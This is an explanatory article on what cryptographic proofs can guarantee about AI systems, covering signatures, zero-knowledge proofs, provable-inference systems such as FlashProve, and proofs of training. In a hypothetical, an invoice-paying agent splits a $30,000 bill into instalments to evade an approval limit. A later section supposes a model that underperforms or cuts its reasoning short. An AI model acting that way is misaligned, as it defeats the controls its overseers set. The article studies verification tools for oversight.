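# Cryptography and AI alignment: what could be proved about how an AI system will behave

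## What is a cryptographic guarantee, and what would alignment ask of it?

Cryptography is the study of how people can communicate and compute safely when somebody is trying to cheat them. It began with secret writing and now covers signatures, payments and proofs that a distant computer did its work correctly. AI alignment is a younger subject that aims for AI systems that pursue what people intend, including in cases those people did not foresee. Joining the two is of interest partly because cryptographers routinely prove theorems about how a system will hold up against an intelligent opponent, and alignment researchers mostly lack such theorems. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who taught MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), describe their field as "a playbook for building trust on untrusted platforms" and gave one module of the course to robustness and alignment.

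Whether cryptography's approach carries over to AI alignment depends on exactly what its theorems guarantee. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The agent is a language model with access to the company's mailbox and bank account. It reads each bill, decides whether the company owes the money, and sends a payment order to the bank. The company would like to be sure of several things about this agent, and they are easy to confuse.

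### The cryptographer's recipe

*Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026) teaches the method as a series of steps. The cryptographer first defines the task, then models the adversary by writing down what she can see, what she may ask for and how much computing time she has. Next, the cryptographer defines security by specifying the exact event that counts as the adversary's success. The cryptographer builds a scheme only after these steps are complete. The last step is a proof, usually a *reduction*, which shows how to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a method for solving a mathematical problem that experts believe no feasible computation can solve. The scheme is therefore secure unless that belief, called the *hardness assumption*, is false.

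The adversary comes before the scheme because security only has meaning relative to some adversary, as Moraitaki and Pulling (2026) stress in *Lecture 4*, a set of student notes from the same course. They also give Kerckhoffs's principle, the nineteenth-century rule of assuming that the adversary knows everything about the system except the secret key and the honest parties' random choices. Within those limits she may follow any strategy. A cryptographic theorem therefore covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided they fit the model, which testing cannot do.

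A cryptographic *guarantee* is a proved statement that specifies what is claimed, against which adversaries, under which assumptions and with what chance of error. A typical security theorem includes all four. In the template that a UMass cryptography course gives its students, no adversary running for time at most *t* can break scheme X in security model Y with probability above ε, assuming that no algorithm running for time *t′* solves problem Z with probability above ε′. If any of these parts is missing, it is hard to know what the proof has ruled out.

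Hardness is the most common assumption, but there are others. Some protocols assume that fewer than a third of the participants will collude, and some assume that a piece of hardware works as specified. The recipe can also end in a proof that no scheme meets the definition. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan suggest three responses to such a proof: weaken the definition of security, weaken the adversary, or look for a new assumption.

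### Digital signatures, worked through

A digital signature lets one party vouch for a message in a way that anyone can check. The signer keeps a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. The invoice agent could sign each payment order, and the bank would pay only on orders that pass the check. Cryptocurrencies already work like this. In an example from MIT's *Foundations of Cryptography*, a payment is the signed message "$x paid to *vk′*", where *vk′* is the recipient's verification key.

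Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed digital signatures in 1976, and for some years people called signature schemes secure without specifying against what. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) reviews the resulting failures, including Michael Rabin's scheme. In that scheme, the signer publishes a number *n*, the product of two large secret primes, and signs a message by finding its square root modulo *n*. Anyone can check the signature by squaring it. Rabin showed that forging a signature on a given message was as hard as factoring *n*, provided the attacker saw only signatures on messages she had not chosen. If she can choose the messages, she can break the scheme. She picks a random *x*, asks for a signature on *x*², and gets back some square root *y*. About half the time, the greatest common divisor of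 *x* + *y* and *n* is one of the secret primes. Rabin's proof was correct, but it covered only a weaker attacker who could not choose which messages were signed.

The stronger adversary is also the realistic one. Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind a notary public, who must sign more or less any document that a client brings in. The invoice agent is in much the same position, because suppliers write the invoices and so have a large say in what it signs. The modern definition gives the adversary this power in the form of a game:

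1. A challenger generates a pair of keys and hands the verification key to the adversary, Eve.
2. Eve submits any message she likes and receives a genuine signature on it. She may do this many times, choosing each message in the light of the signatures she already has.
3. Eve produces a message and a signature. She wins if the signature passes the check and she never asked for a signature on that message.

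Eve wins even if the message is gibberish. This is the least damaging break that Goldwasser and colleagues list, and recovering the secret key is the worst, so a proof that she cannot achieve the least damaging one rules out the rest.

A scheme is secure if every efficient Eve wins with at most *negligible* probability. "Efficient" means that her running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, which now stands for the length of the key. "Negligible" means that her chance of winning eventually falls below 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c*. Moraitaki and Pulling give the example that 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/*n*¹⁰⁰ is not. The example can mislead, because at *n* = 128 the second number is far smaller than the first, and it stays smaller until *n* is near a thousand. The definition only describes what happens as *n* grows, so anyone who wants to know how safe a particular key is needs actual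 figures for ε and *t*.

Leslie Lamport's one-time signature is simple enough to show a whole reduction. It uses a *one-way function* *f*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. To sign a single bit (for example, 1 for "pay" and 0 for "hold"), the signer picks two random secrets, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and publishes *y*₀ = *f*(*x*₀) and *y*₁ = *f*(*x*₁). The signature on a bit is the matching secret, which anyone can check by applying *f* and comparing the result with the published value for that bit.

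Suppose that Eve, after seeing a signature on one bit, can forge a signature on the other with probability ε. Somebody who wants to invert *f* at a given value *y* can use her to do it. He makes up one secret himself, publishes its image in one of the two slots, chosen at random, and puts *y* in the other. Eve asks for a signature on one bit. Half the time he knows the secret for that bit and can answer her. If she then forges a signature on the other bit, her forgery is an inverse of *y*. He therefore succeeds with probability ε/2. If *f* is one-way, ε/2 must be negligible, and so must ε.

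The 1988 scheme can sign many messages, and its reduction turns any forger into a method for factoring large numbers. Bellare and Micali's *How To Sign Given Any Trapdoor Function* later gave a scheme that meets the same definition under a more general assumption. None of these assumptions has been proved. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but even that is unproved, and a proof would settle the P versus NP problem, the most famous open question in computer science.

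When a signature passes, the bank learns that someone holding the key signed this exact message, barring a negligible chance of forgery or an unexpected mathematical advance. It doesn't learn whether the message was true, wise or honestly obtained. Goldwasser and colleagues present this as a strength, since their proof does not depend in any way on which messages people sign. That suits a notary, but it means that if a fraudster sends the agent a bill with a doctored account number and the agent signs the payment order, the signature is valid. The theorem also doesn't cover a thief who copies the key from the company's server, because it assumes Eve starts without the key.

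### Provers, verifiers and sealed boxes

Signatures establish who approved a message. For other claims, cryptographers use a *prover*, who makes a claim and supplies evidence, and a *verifier*, who checks the evidence with less computing power. *Lecture 10* (Kolli and Anand, 2026) starts with factoring. The prover claims that a huge number is the product of two large primes. The verifier may be unable to find the primes herself, but once the prover sends them, she only has to multiply.

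Such a system needs two properties to be useful. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts true claims when the prover follows the rules. *Soundness* means that the verifier has at most a small, stated probability of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover does.

*Lecture 12* (Gozon and Tian, 2026) works through a protocol that shows both. The prover claims that he can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. He puts the colour of each point in a locked box and sends the verifier all the boxes. She picks one line at random, he unlocks the boxes at its two ends, and she checks that the colours differ. If he has a proper colouring, he always passes. If none exists, at least one line fails this check, and on a network with 100 lines she picks a failing line with probability at least 1 in 100. One round could easily miss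 it, so they repeat the protocol with fresh boxes. The probability that a cheating prover passes all of 10,000 rounds is below 1 in 10⁴³.

The locked box is a *commitment*, a string that hides data until its owner reveals it and prevents him from revealing different data unnoticed. The company could publish a short commitment to the agent's weights (the numbers that determine what the model computes) on the day its auditors approve them. If somebody later swaps the model, the new weights will not match the commitment.

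The colouring protocol is also a *zero-knowledge proof*, which means the verifier becomes convinced of the claim and learns nothing else. The prover shuffles the three colours before each round, so the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced the record of the conversation without the prover. She can do that here by guessing which line she will pick, putting two different colours at its ends and filler in the other boxes, and discarding the attempts in which she guessed wrong. Block (2026), in *Advanced Crypto*, gives a more everyday example, in which a user proves to the chat service Discord that he is over 18 and reveals nothing more.

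Colouring networks is important because of a 1986 theorem by Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson, which Kolli and Anand explain. If one-way functions exist, every claim that has a short, efficiently checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof, because one can translate the claim into a colouring problem. But someone must first state the claim precisely enough that a program could check the evidence for it.

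*Attestation* replaces part of the mathematics with hardware. It is a signed statement by a trusted chip about which program it is running. The manufacturer builds a signing key into the chip, the chip computes and signs a fingerprint of the program loaded on it, and a distant party checks the signature. The bank could therefore demand evidence that the approved invoice program is running unaltered on the company's rented server. That evidence depends entirely on the chip being trustworthy. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list Intel's SGX (2015) and Nvidia's H100 (2023) as trusted hardware, but warn their students about bugs, side-channel attacks (which extract secrets through signals such as timing or power use), and blind trust in the manufacturers.

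### Wants and written conditions

A *specification* is a precise written condition that a system, answer or action either meets or fails, such as "The signature passes the check and Eve never asked for it". Alignment starts from a less precise goal. *AI Alignment and LLMs* (Wood-Thomas, 2022) uses a definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, for whom the problem is to create "an agent that behaves in accordance with what a human wants". It compares this problem to the old story of the genie in the lamp, who gives his master what he asked for, which may not be what he wanted. The *specification gap* is the difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted.

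In their lecture Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan divide the alignment problem into two difficulties. One is that the objectives a model ends up with after training diverge from human ones. The other is how to formalise "doing what humans want" so that the formal version stays stable under optimisation and still works for more capable systems. The second is a difficulty with the "define security" step of their own recipe. (People also disagree about the target: teaching slides from Stanford raise the question of whether to align systems to preferences at all, or to the standards that go with a social role, which for the invoice agent might be those of a good bookkeeper.)

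### Four claims about one agent

Suppose the company has a written rule that the agent may pay a bill only if it cites an approved purchase order and the account belongs to a listed supplier. Payments of $10,000 or more also need the finance director's signature. At least four different claims could reassure the company.

**This computation was run.** An example is the claim that the model the auditors approved, and no other, produced this payment order from this invoice. Attestation supports this kind of claim, and so does *provable inference*, a cryptographic proof that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. Either would expose a swapped model or an order that somebody altered on its way to the bank. Neither shows that the decision was good, because the approved model can run correctly and still accept a forged invoice.

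**This output or action meets a written condition.** A checker compares the payment order with the purchase orders, the supplier list and the limit. The result does not depend on which model wrote the order, or on whether a model wrote it at all. Unlike a test score, the claim is about this particular payment. Gozon and Tian illustrate the difference with surgery: a patient who hears that one in a hundred dies wants to know whether he will be the one. An agent that got 99 out of 100 test invoices right has an average-case record, while checking every order gives something closer to a worst-case guarantee. That guarantee covers only what the rule checks, so a payment would still pass if the supplier cited a genuine purchase order but billed for goods that never arrived.

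**This system is unable to do X.** Suppose X is "make a single payment of $10,000 or more without the director's signature". The bank refuses large orders that lack her signature, and the agent has never had her key. The agent is in Eve's place in the forgery game, so the theorem applies whatever the agent's goals are and however it acquired them. This claim is stronger than a check on one order because it covers everything the agent might attempt within the security model. But the agent could still persuade the director by email to sign, which would not be forgery.

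**This system pursues what we want.** The company wants the agent to pay its debts, query odd bills and respect the purpose of its controls. Suppose a listed supplier sends a genuine bill for $30,000 while the director is on holiday, and the agent pays it in four instalments of $7,500. The approved model ran, each instalment met the rule, and nobody forged a signature, so all the earlier claims hold. The company has still lost the control it thought it had. It should add a ban on splitting payments, but somebody has to think of splitting before a rule can forbid it.

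People currently rely on judgement to support claims of this last kind. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, contains the opinion that most current large language models are "pretty well aligned". That may be a fair reading of a good deal of evidence, but unlike the UMass template, it has no adversary, no stated chance of error and no assumption whose failure would show it was wrong.

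Cryptography was built to support claims that a person without the key cannot do something, such as read a message or forge a signature. The key is a secret that somebody can define and withhold. A claim that the invoice agent cannot persuade the director would be about the agent's skill, and no key is involved. From the mid-1980s, interactive proofs extended the field to claims about computations and written conditions. Checking a large language model is much harder than checking the colouring of a network, though, and how far the methods can scale is partly a matter of engineering. Proving that an agent pursues what the company wants raises an earlier problem, because nobody has yet written down the game that such an agent would have to win.

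## Can we prove which model produced an answer?

Companies often rent the language models they use. The invoice agent might send each bill to a provider's server and receive a payment order back. Solberg notes in *Sable* (2026) that a client in that position receives "text and nothing else". The provider could have run a smaller model, stored the weights at lower precision than it advertised or cut the answer short, and the text might still look competent. Auditors have a similar problem, because their results may no longer apply if the provider serves a different version of the model from the one they tested. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* that proving which version is running drew considerable attention at the workshop for this reason.

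Provable inference is meant to solve this. The provider commits to the model's weights once and then sends a proof with each answer. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains that this suits both sides because the user gets a mathematical guarantee and the provider never has to reveal weights that cost a great deal to train. The claim to be proved is that *y* = M(*x*), where M is the committed model, *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer. A user with the weights and enough graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large models) could check this by running M on *x* herself. The proof is only useful if checking it takes much less computation than that.

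### Turning a model into equations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes which token should come next. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying a matrix (a grid of numbers) of data by a matrix of weights. The layer also performs other steps between the multiplications, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions.

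The prover first commits to the weights, usually with a Merkle tree. He hashes each block of weights to get a short fingerprint that nobody knows how to forge. He then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint, called the root, is left. Changing any weight would change the root. In practice, he encodes the weights with an error-correcting code before hashing them, so that even a small change affects many positions and a few random look-ups will probably find it.

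Next he writes every step of the model as equations over a *finite field*, a number system that contains only the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, for some prime *p*, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *p*. With *p* = 7, 3 × 5 = 1. Solberg's system, Sable, uses *p* = 2,130,706,433. The checks below rely on arithmetic in a finite field being exact and on how polynomials behave in it. But an equation can hold in the field and be false for ordinary numbers, as 3 × 5 = 1 is, and a cheating prover could exploit the difference. Solberg therefore calculates how large each quantity in the model can get. For example, adding up 32,768 products of 8-bit integers gives at most about half a billion, which is well below *p*, so the sum cannot wrap round.

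Steps such as softmax are awkward to write as equations. For these, the prover uses a public table of inputs and their correct outputs, and proves that every input-output pair used is in the table. Sable's table has about 67 million rows.

### Freivalds' check

The matrix products take most of the computation, so the verifier needs a way to check a product without redoing it. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found one in the 1970s. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover claims that AB is the matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

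The verifier picks a random vector *r*, say (1, 2). She multiplies B by *r* and gets (17, 23), then multiplies A by that and gets (63, 143). She then multiplies C by *r* and also gets (63, 143), so she accepts. If the prover had written 51 in place of 50, C times *r* would have been (63, 145) and she would have caught him.

A wrong matrix passes only if its errors cancel when she multiplies by *r*. If a row of C has a wrong entry in column *j*, then once the other entries of *r* are fixed, only one value of *r*'s *j*-th entry makes the errors in that row cancel. If she draws the entries of *r* at random from a field of *p* elements, a false claim therefore passes with probability at most 1/*p*, which for Sable's prime is about one in two billion. If she uses only zeros and ones, the bound is 1/2, and twenty repetitions bring it below one in a million.

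She must keep *r* secret until the prover has committed to C. If he knew that *r* would be (1, 2), he could change the bottom row of C from (43, 50) to (45, 49), and the check would still pass because 45 + 2 × 49 = 143.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3*n*². For *n* = 1,000, the check takes three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the full product.

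### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' verifier has to hold all three matrices, but a customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights. The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992, avoids this problem. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of an enormous sum while the verifier does almost none of the addition.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, such as 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 7 + 4 × 8 = 70. If we number the four positions in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and call the two bits *s* and *t*, then 1 + 2*s* + *t* gives 1, 2, 3, 4, and 5 + 2*s* + *t* gives 5, 6, 7, 8. The prover's claim is now that the polynomial *g*(*s*, *t*) = (1 + 2*s* + *t*)(5 + 2*s* + *t*) adds up to 70 over the four settings of the bits. The polynomial also has values when *s* and *t* are numbers other than 0 and 1, and the verifier uses these values to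 test the prover.

1. The prover adds *g*(*s*, 0) to *g*(*s*, 1) and sends the result, 17 + 28*s* + 8*s*². The verifier works out its values at *s* = 0 and *s* = 1, which are 17 and 53, and checks that they add up to 70.
2. She picks a random value for *s*, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives 173 there, so he now has to show that *g*(3, 0) + *g*(3, 1) = 173.
3. He sends *g*(3, *t*), which is 77 + 18*t* + *t*². Its values at 0 and 1 are 77 and 96, and they add up to 173 as they should. She picks a random value for *t*, say 2, where his polynomial gives 117.
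4. She works out *g*(3, 2) for herself. It is 9 × 13 = 117, so she accepts.

Now suppose that he claims the sum is 71. The true polynomial in step 1 adds up to 70, so he has to send a different one, perhaps 17 + 29*s* + 8*s*². It passes the first test, because 17 + 54 = 71. But at *s* = 3 it gives 176 instead of the true value, 173, so he now has to defend another false claim, about a shorter sum. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at two points at most, so the probability that her random choice of *s* makes his new claim true is at most 2/*p*. The same thing happens in the next round, and in the end his claim is about a single value, which she can check.

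Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a sum of a million products takes twenty rounds. The probability that a false claim passes every round is at most 40/*p*, or about one in 50 million for Sable's prime. That is too high when a proof has thousands of such steps and the prover can keep trying, so Solberg draws the random values from a much larger field. He estimates the chance that a cheating prover gets lucky in any one round of the whole proof at about 1 in 10³¹, after allowing for the extra computation each attempt would require.

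### Tying the layers together

In step 4 the verifier needed the values of both lists at a random point. When one list holds weights, the prover opens the commitment there by proving that the committed weights give the value he states. When the other list holds data from inside the model, it is the output of the layer below, so its value at the random point is a new claim about that layer, which the prover and verifier can settle with another sum-check. They work backwards from the answer, layer by layer, until they reach the prompt, which the verifier already knows. If the prover changed anything between two layers, the claims on either side would not match.

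Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum developed this layer-by-layer method, known as GKR. Shahabi's *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* explains that the method suits neural networks because the prover can commit to only the inputs and outputs, whereas older methods often needed a computationally heavy commitment for every intermediate step. Some current systems combine the two approaches, and Sable also commits to the intermediate data.

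To avoid exchanging thousands of messages with a server for each answer, the prover gets each "random" value by hashing everything he has sent so far. He can't know the value before he fixes his message, much as he couldn't know *r* before he fixed C. This turns the conversation into a single file that anyone can check later, but it requires assuming that the hash function behaves like a random one.

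### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, released a research prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each response came from that model. The proofs are zkSNARKs, short zero-knowledge proofs that can be checked without interacting with the prover. Anthropic lists checking whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use.

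The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

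Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model on vLLM, a widely used inference engine, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this comparison is with the time vLLM takes to process prompts. The speed of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens in the 1,024-token window that the prover works through, and the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. At that speed, one window takes a little over nine seconds. The team also tried a setting that checks every token of a reply and measured no difference in speed, but Solberg notes that this setting applies a looser test than checking whether each token was the model's top choice.

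Even so, this is a large advance on earlier work. According to Anthropic's comparison, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. Infobae also reports the restrictions Anthropic acknowledges. FlashProve works only for contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than many invoices with their email threads. It requires a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and someone who timed the prover might learn something about the weights.

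The team wrote its security proofs in Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. The proofs cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge property. They also show that a slow reference verifier, written in Lean, accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. People would normally use a faster C++ verifier, for which there is no similar proof, although it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. The prover has not been formally verified either. This matters less for soundness, because a faulty prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but a faulty prover could leak the weights.

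Anthropic also warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three versions of the system and may not match. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but somebody still has to read the definitions and decide whether they describe the system in the paper, so there is a small specification gap here too.

### Sable and DeepProve

Sable proves a 4,096-token sequence through all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents. The proof covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop and the random choices between likely tokens. But it is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check. It also isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

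*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a system for two smaller models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3. The system uses sum-checks and lookup tables, and it also covers every token of the answer. A model writes one token at a time, and reproducing that process inside a proof would take a lot of computation, so the prover takes the finished text and certifies that it is the right output. The system proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, or up to 1,855 when it spreads the work over several machines. Checking takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. These speeds are hard to compare with FlashProve's because the models, hardware and claims all differ.

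Whether such costs are acceptable depends on how the answer will be used. A chat service could hardly afford to multiply its computing bill by 70, but a company might be willing to spend six cents before paying a $7,500 invoice.

### The trouble with rounding

The equations above work only with whole numbers, but language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. If the two 4s are added first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU may change the order from one run to the next, for example when it handles a different number of requests at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model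 picks when two candidates are almost tied. Every later token is then based on a different text.

A proof that *y* = M(*x*) needs an M that always gives the same *y* for the same *x*. The designers of these systems therefore replace the model with an integer version, made by rounding its weights and data to a coarser scale. Providers already use this kind of rounding, called *quantisation*, to save memory, but for a proof the designers must specify every rounding step precisely. The integer version is a slightly different model. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. He reports that FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

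Small differences add up over a long reply. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, only about one 100-token reply in a thousand would match completely. Anthropic's team compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's top choices, and Ticong reports that none matched at every position, even though the provider had not cheated.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, describes this as a basic flaw. It argues that FlashProve proves things about a surrogate that nobody serves, and that an honest provider whose real model gives a different answer can't produce a proof at all. Solberg would reply that the provider should serve the integer model itself. That seems reasonable if the model is good enough, and the evidence so far is encouraging. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points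 of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Song proposes in a preprint to leave the served model unchanged and allow for rounding. The prover records the floating-point computation, and the verifier checks whether randomly chosen blocks of it fall within the error that rounding could cause. This gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply, and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheats, such as swapping the whole model, would corrupt far more than half. That may be true of a provider who wants to save money, but changing one token in a payment order can be enough to change the amount. Lowering the share that could be corrupted undetected to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much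 work.

### Cheaper checks

Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) has the prover commit to the *execution trace*, the record of all intermediate values in the computation. The verifier then checks only the entries along a few random paths from the output back to the input. Proving takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof.

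A verifier who checks only a few entries can miss a cheat. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for cases where she can ask many times or where a provider who is caught faces a penalty. If, for example, she had a 1% chance of catching a cheat on any one answer, a provider who cheated on 500 answers would escape detection less than 1% of the time, but one who cheated only once, on a large payment, would escape 99% of the time.

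The argument for security also changes. It rests on a statistical property of neural networks, that models which behave differently leave clearly different traces. The researchers checked this on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B. They also tried several natural ways of faking a trace, and all of them failed. Confidence in this method therefore comes partly from attacks that people have already tried, whereas the soundness bound in a sum-check covers every strategy a cheating prover might invent.

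Some customers already encrypt their prompts in a way that lets the provider run the model without reading them. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, use this to check which model the provider ran. The customer hides three "sentinel" tokens at random places in the prompt, chosen from a list for which she already knows the model's correct outputs. The provider can't tell which tokens are sentinels. If the outputs for those tokens are correct, she concludes that the provider ran the right model.

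The test separates models well. When Pal and colleagues ran the same model under different conditions, rounding noise changed its outputs by at most 10.9 on their scale. Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed the outputs by at least 3,499, and even one more training step changed them by 471. With a 100-token prompt, the chance of guessing where the sentinels are is about 1 in 177,000.

But sentinels provide little evidence about the other tokens. A provider who drops one token at random from a 100-token prompt still passes about 97% of the time. This saves him almost nothing, and he can't choose which token to drop, but the customer may get a wrong answer that passed the check. She also has to trust whoever compiled the list of correct outputs. The encryption is also slow. Pal and colleagues report that one version of their approach was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system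 they compared it with, on a single pass through Llama-2-7B, but that figure predates FlashProve.

A verifier who has her own copy of the model can use an even simpler method. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact hash of the model's intermediate values, designed so that small rounding differences do not matter. This would work for an auditor with the weights, but not for an ordinary customer of a closed model.

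### What a valid proof establishes

If the invoice agent's provider uses a full proof system and the proof passes, the company knows that the weights behind the published commitment turn this prompt into this payment order under the stated integer arithmetic (*y* = M(*x*)). This holds barring a negligible chance of error and a failure of the cryptographic assumptions.

The proof does not depend on whether *y* is a good answer. If somebody asks M for help with a crime and M gives it, the proof is just as valid and still takes 17 seconds to check. If whoever trained M planted hidden behaviour in it, the commitment covers that behaviour too.

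The proof also doesn't establish which model M is. The commitment is only a string of characters, so somebody has to link it to the model that the auditors tested. Anyone can do this by recomputing the string if the weights are public, but if they are closed, the auditors need the provider's help to confirm that the weights they tested are the ones the provider committed to. A provider who commits to a weak model under a famous name at the start can still give a valid proof for every later answer. Proofs of training address the separate question of how M got its weights.

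With the proof, the company can be sure that the model the auditors tested also handled today's invoice. It would also notice if an intruder had replaced the model on the provider's server, as long as it refused to act on any order that came without a proof. But the proof doesn't make the auditors' test results any more reliable.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 a dispute arose over silently degraded answers in Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. No proof was available to settle it. FlashProve appeared five months later, and Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to build it into its commercial services. Answers can get worse in several ways, and if every answer had carried a proof, what the proofs showed would have depended on how the answers were degraded.

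The provider might send some requests to a cheaper model or run the same model at lower precision. Proofs would expose both, because the provider could not produce a valid proof that the answer matched the commitment to Fable 5. Users would learn that something else had produced the answer, but not what it was or why the provider used it.

The provider might also keep the weights but change something else, such as adding a hidden instruction to the prompt or reducing how much the model reasons before it answers. Whether a proof would detect this depends on what the provider committed to. A hidden instruction is part of *x*, and a user who can't see all of *x* can't check that *y* = M(*x*). In Song's design, the provider commits to the hidden prompts and reasoning settings as well as the weights, so a later change to any of them would be detected. The commitment would not reveal what the hidden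 prompt contained, so an instruction to give weaker answers would go undetected if it had been there from the start.

Finally, the weights themselves might produce the weaker answers. A developer could train a model to underperform on certain subjects without telling the user, or a model could learn to cut its reasoning short. Song explicitly excludes the second case from his guarantee. In both cases, the committed model would run exactly as promised, and every weaker answer would come with a valid proof.

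## Does proof of how a model was trained or tested tell us how it will behave?

Provable inference takes the committed weights as given. The company that uses the invoice agent might also want to know how the provider trained the model, or just how well it scores on a test. Cryptographers have built proofs of both, but neither shows what the model will do with next month's invoices.

### What a proof of training certifies

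Training usually starts from random weights, takes the examples in random order, and changes the weights in many small steps. In each step, the trainer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures its error, works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed (the *backward pass*), and adjusts the weights. If the trainer fixes every random choice in advance, for example by publishing a seed from which a program generates them all, training becomes an ordinary computation, Train(data, randomness) = *h*, where *h* is the finished model.

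A proof of training shows that running the stated program on the committed data, with the stated randomness, produces the committed weights. The trainer proves each step much as they would prove an inference, but also proves the backward pass and the weight update, and shows that each step started from the weights the previous step produced. Both the data and the weights can stay secret.

Such a proof also lets auditors ask about the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKAudit, a system in which the provider first proves that training on a committed dataset produced the committed weights. Auditors can then request the value of any function of the hidden data and weights. This could have helped in the Claude Fable 5 dispute, because a well-chosen query might have revealed any examples in the committed data that trained the model to underperform.

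### What it costs in 2026

Kaizen, a system from 2024, proves complete training steps. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), Kaizen takes 15 minutes per step for a version of the image classifier VGG-11 with about 10 million parameters. At that rate, a thousand steps would take more than ten days. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reported less than a second per step for a network of similar size, but the two systems combine steps in different ways, so their times are hard to compare.

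For large language models, researchers have mostly worked on proofs of *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model for a particular job. A method called LoRA reduces the computation needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the forward pass, backward pass and update for models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the proving time at 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one GPU.

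*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports lower figures, 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues could not find what model size they were for. Checking the final proof, which is 4.1 MB, takes a laptop less than a fifth of a second.

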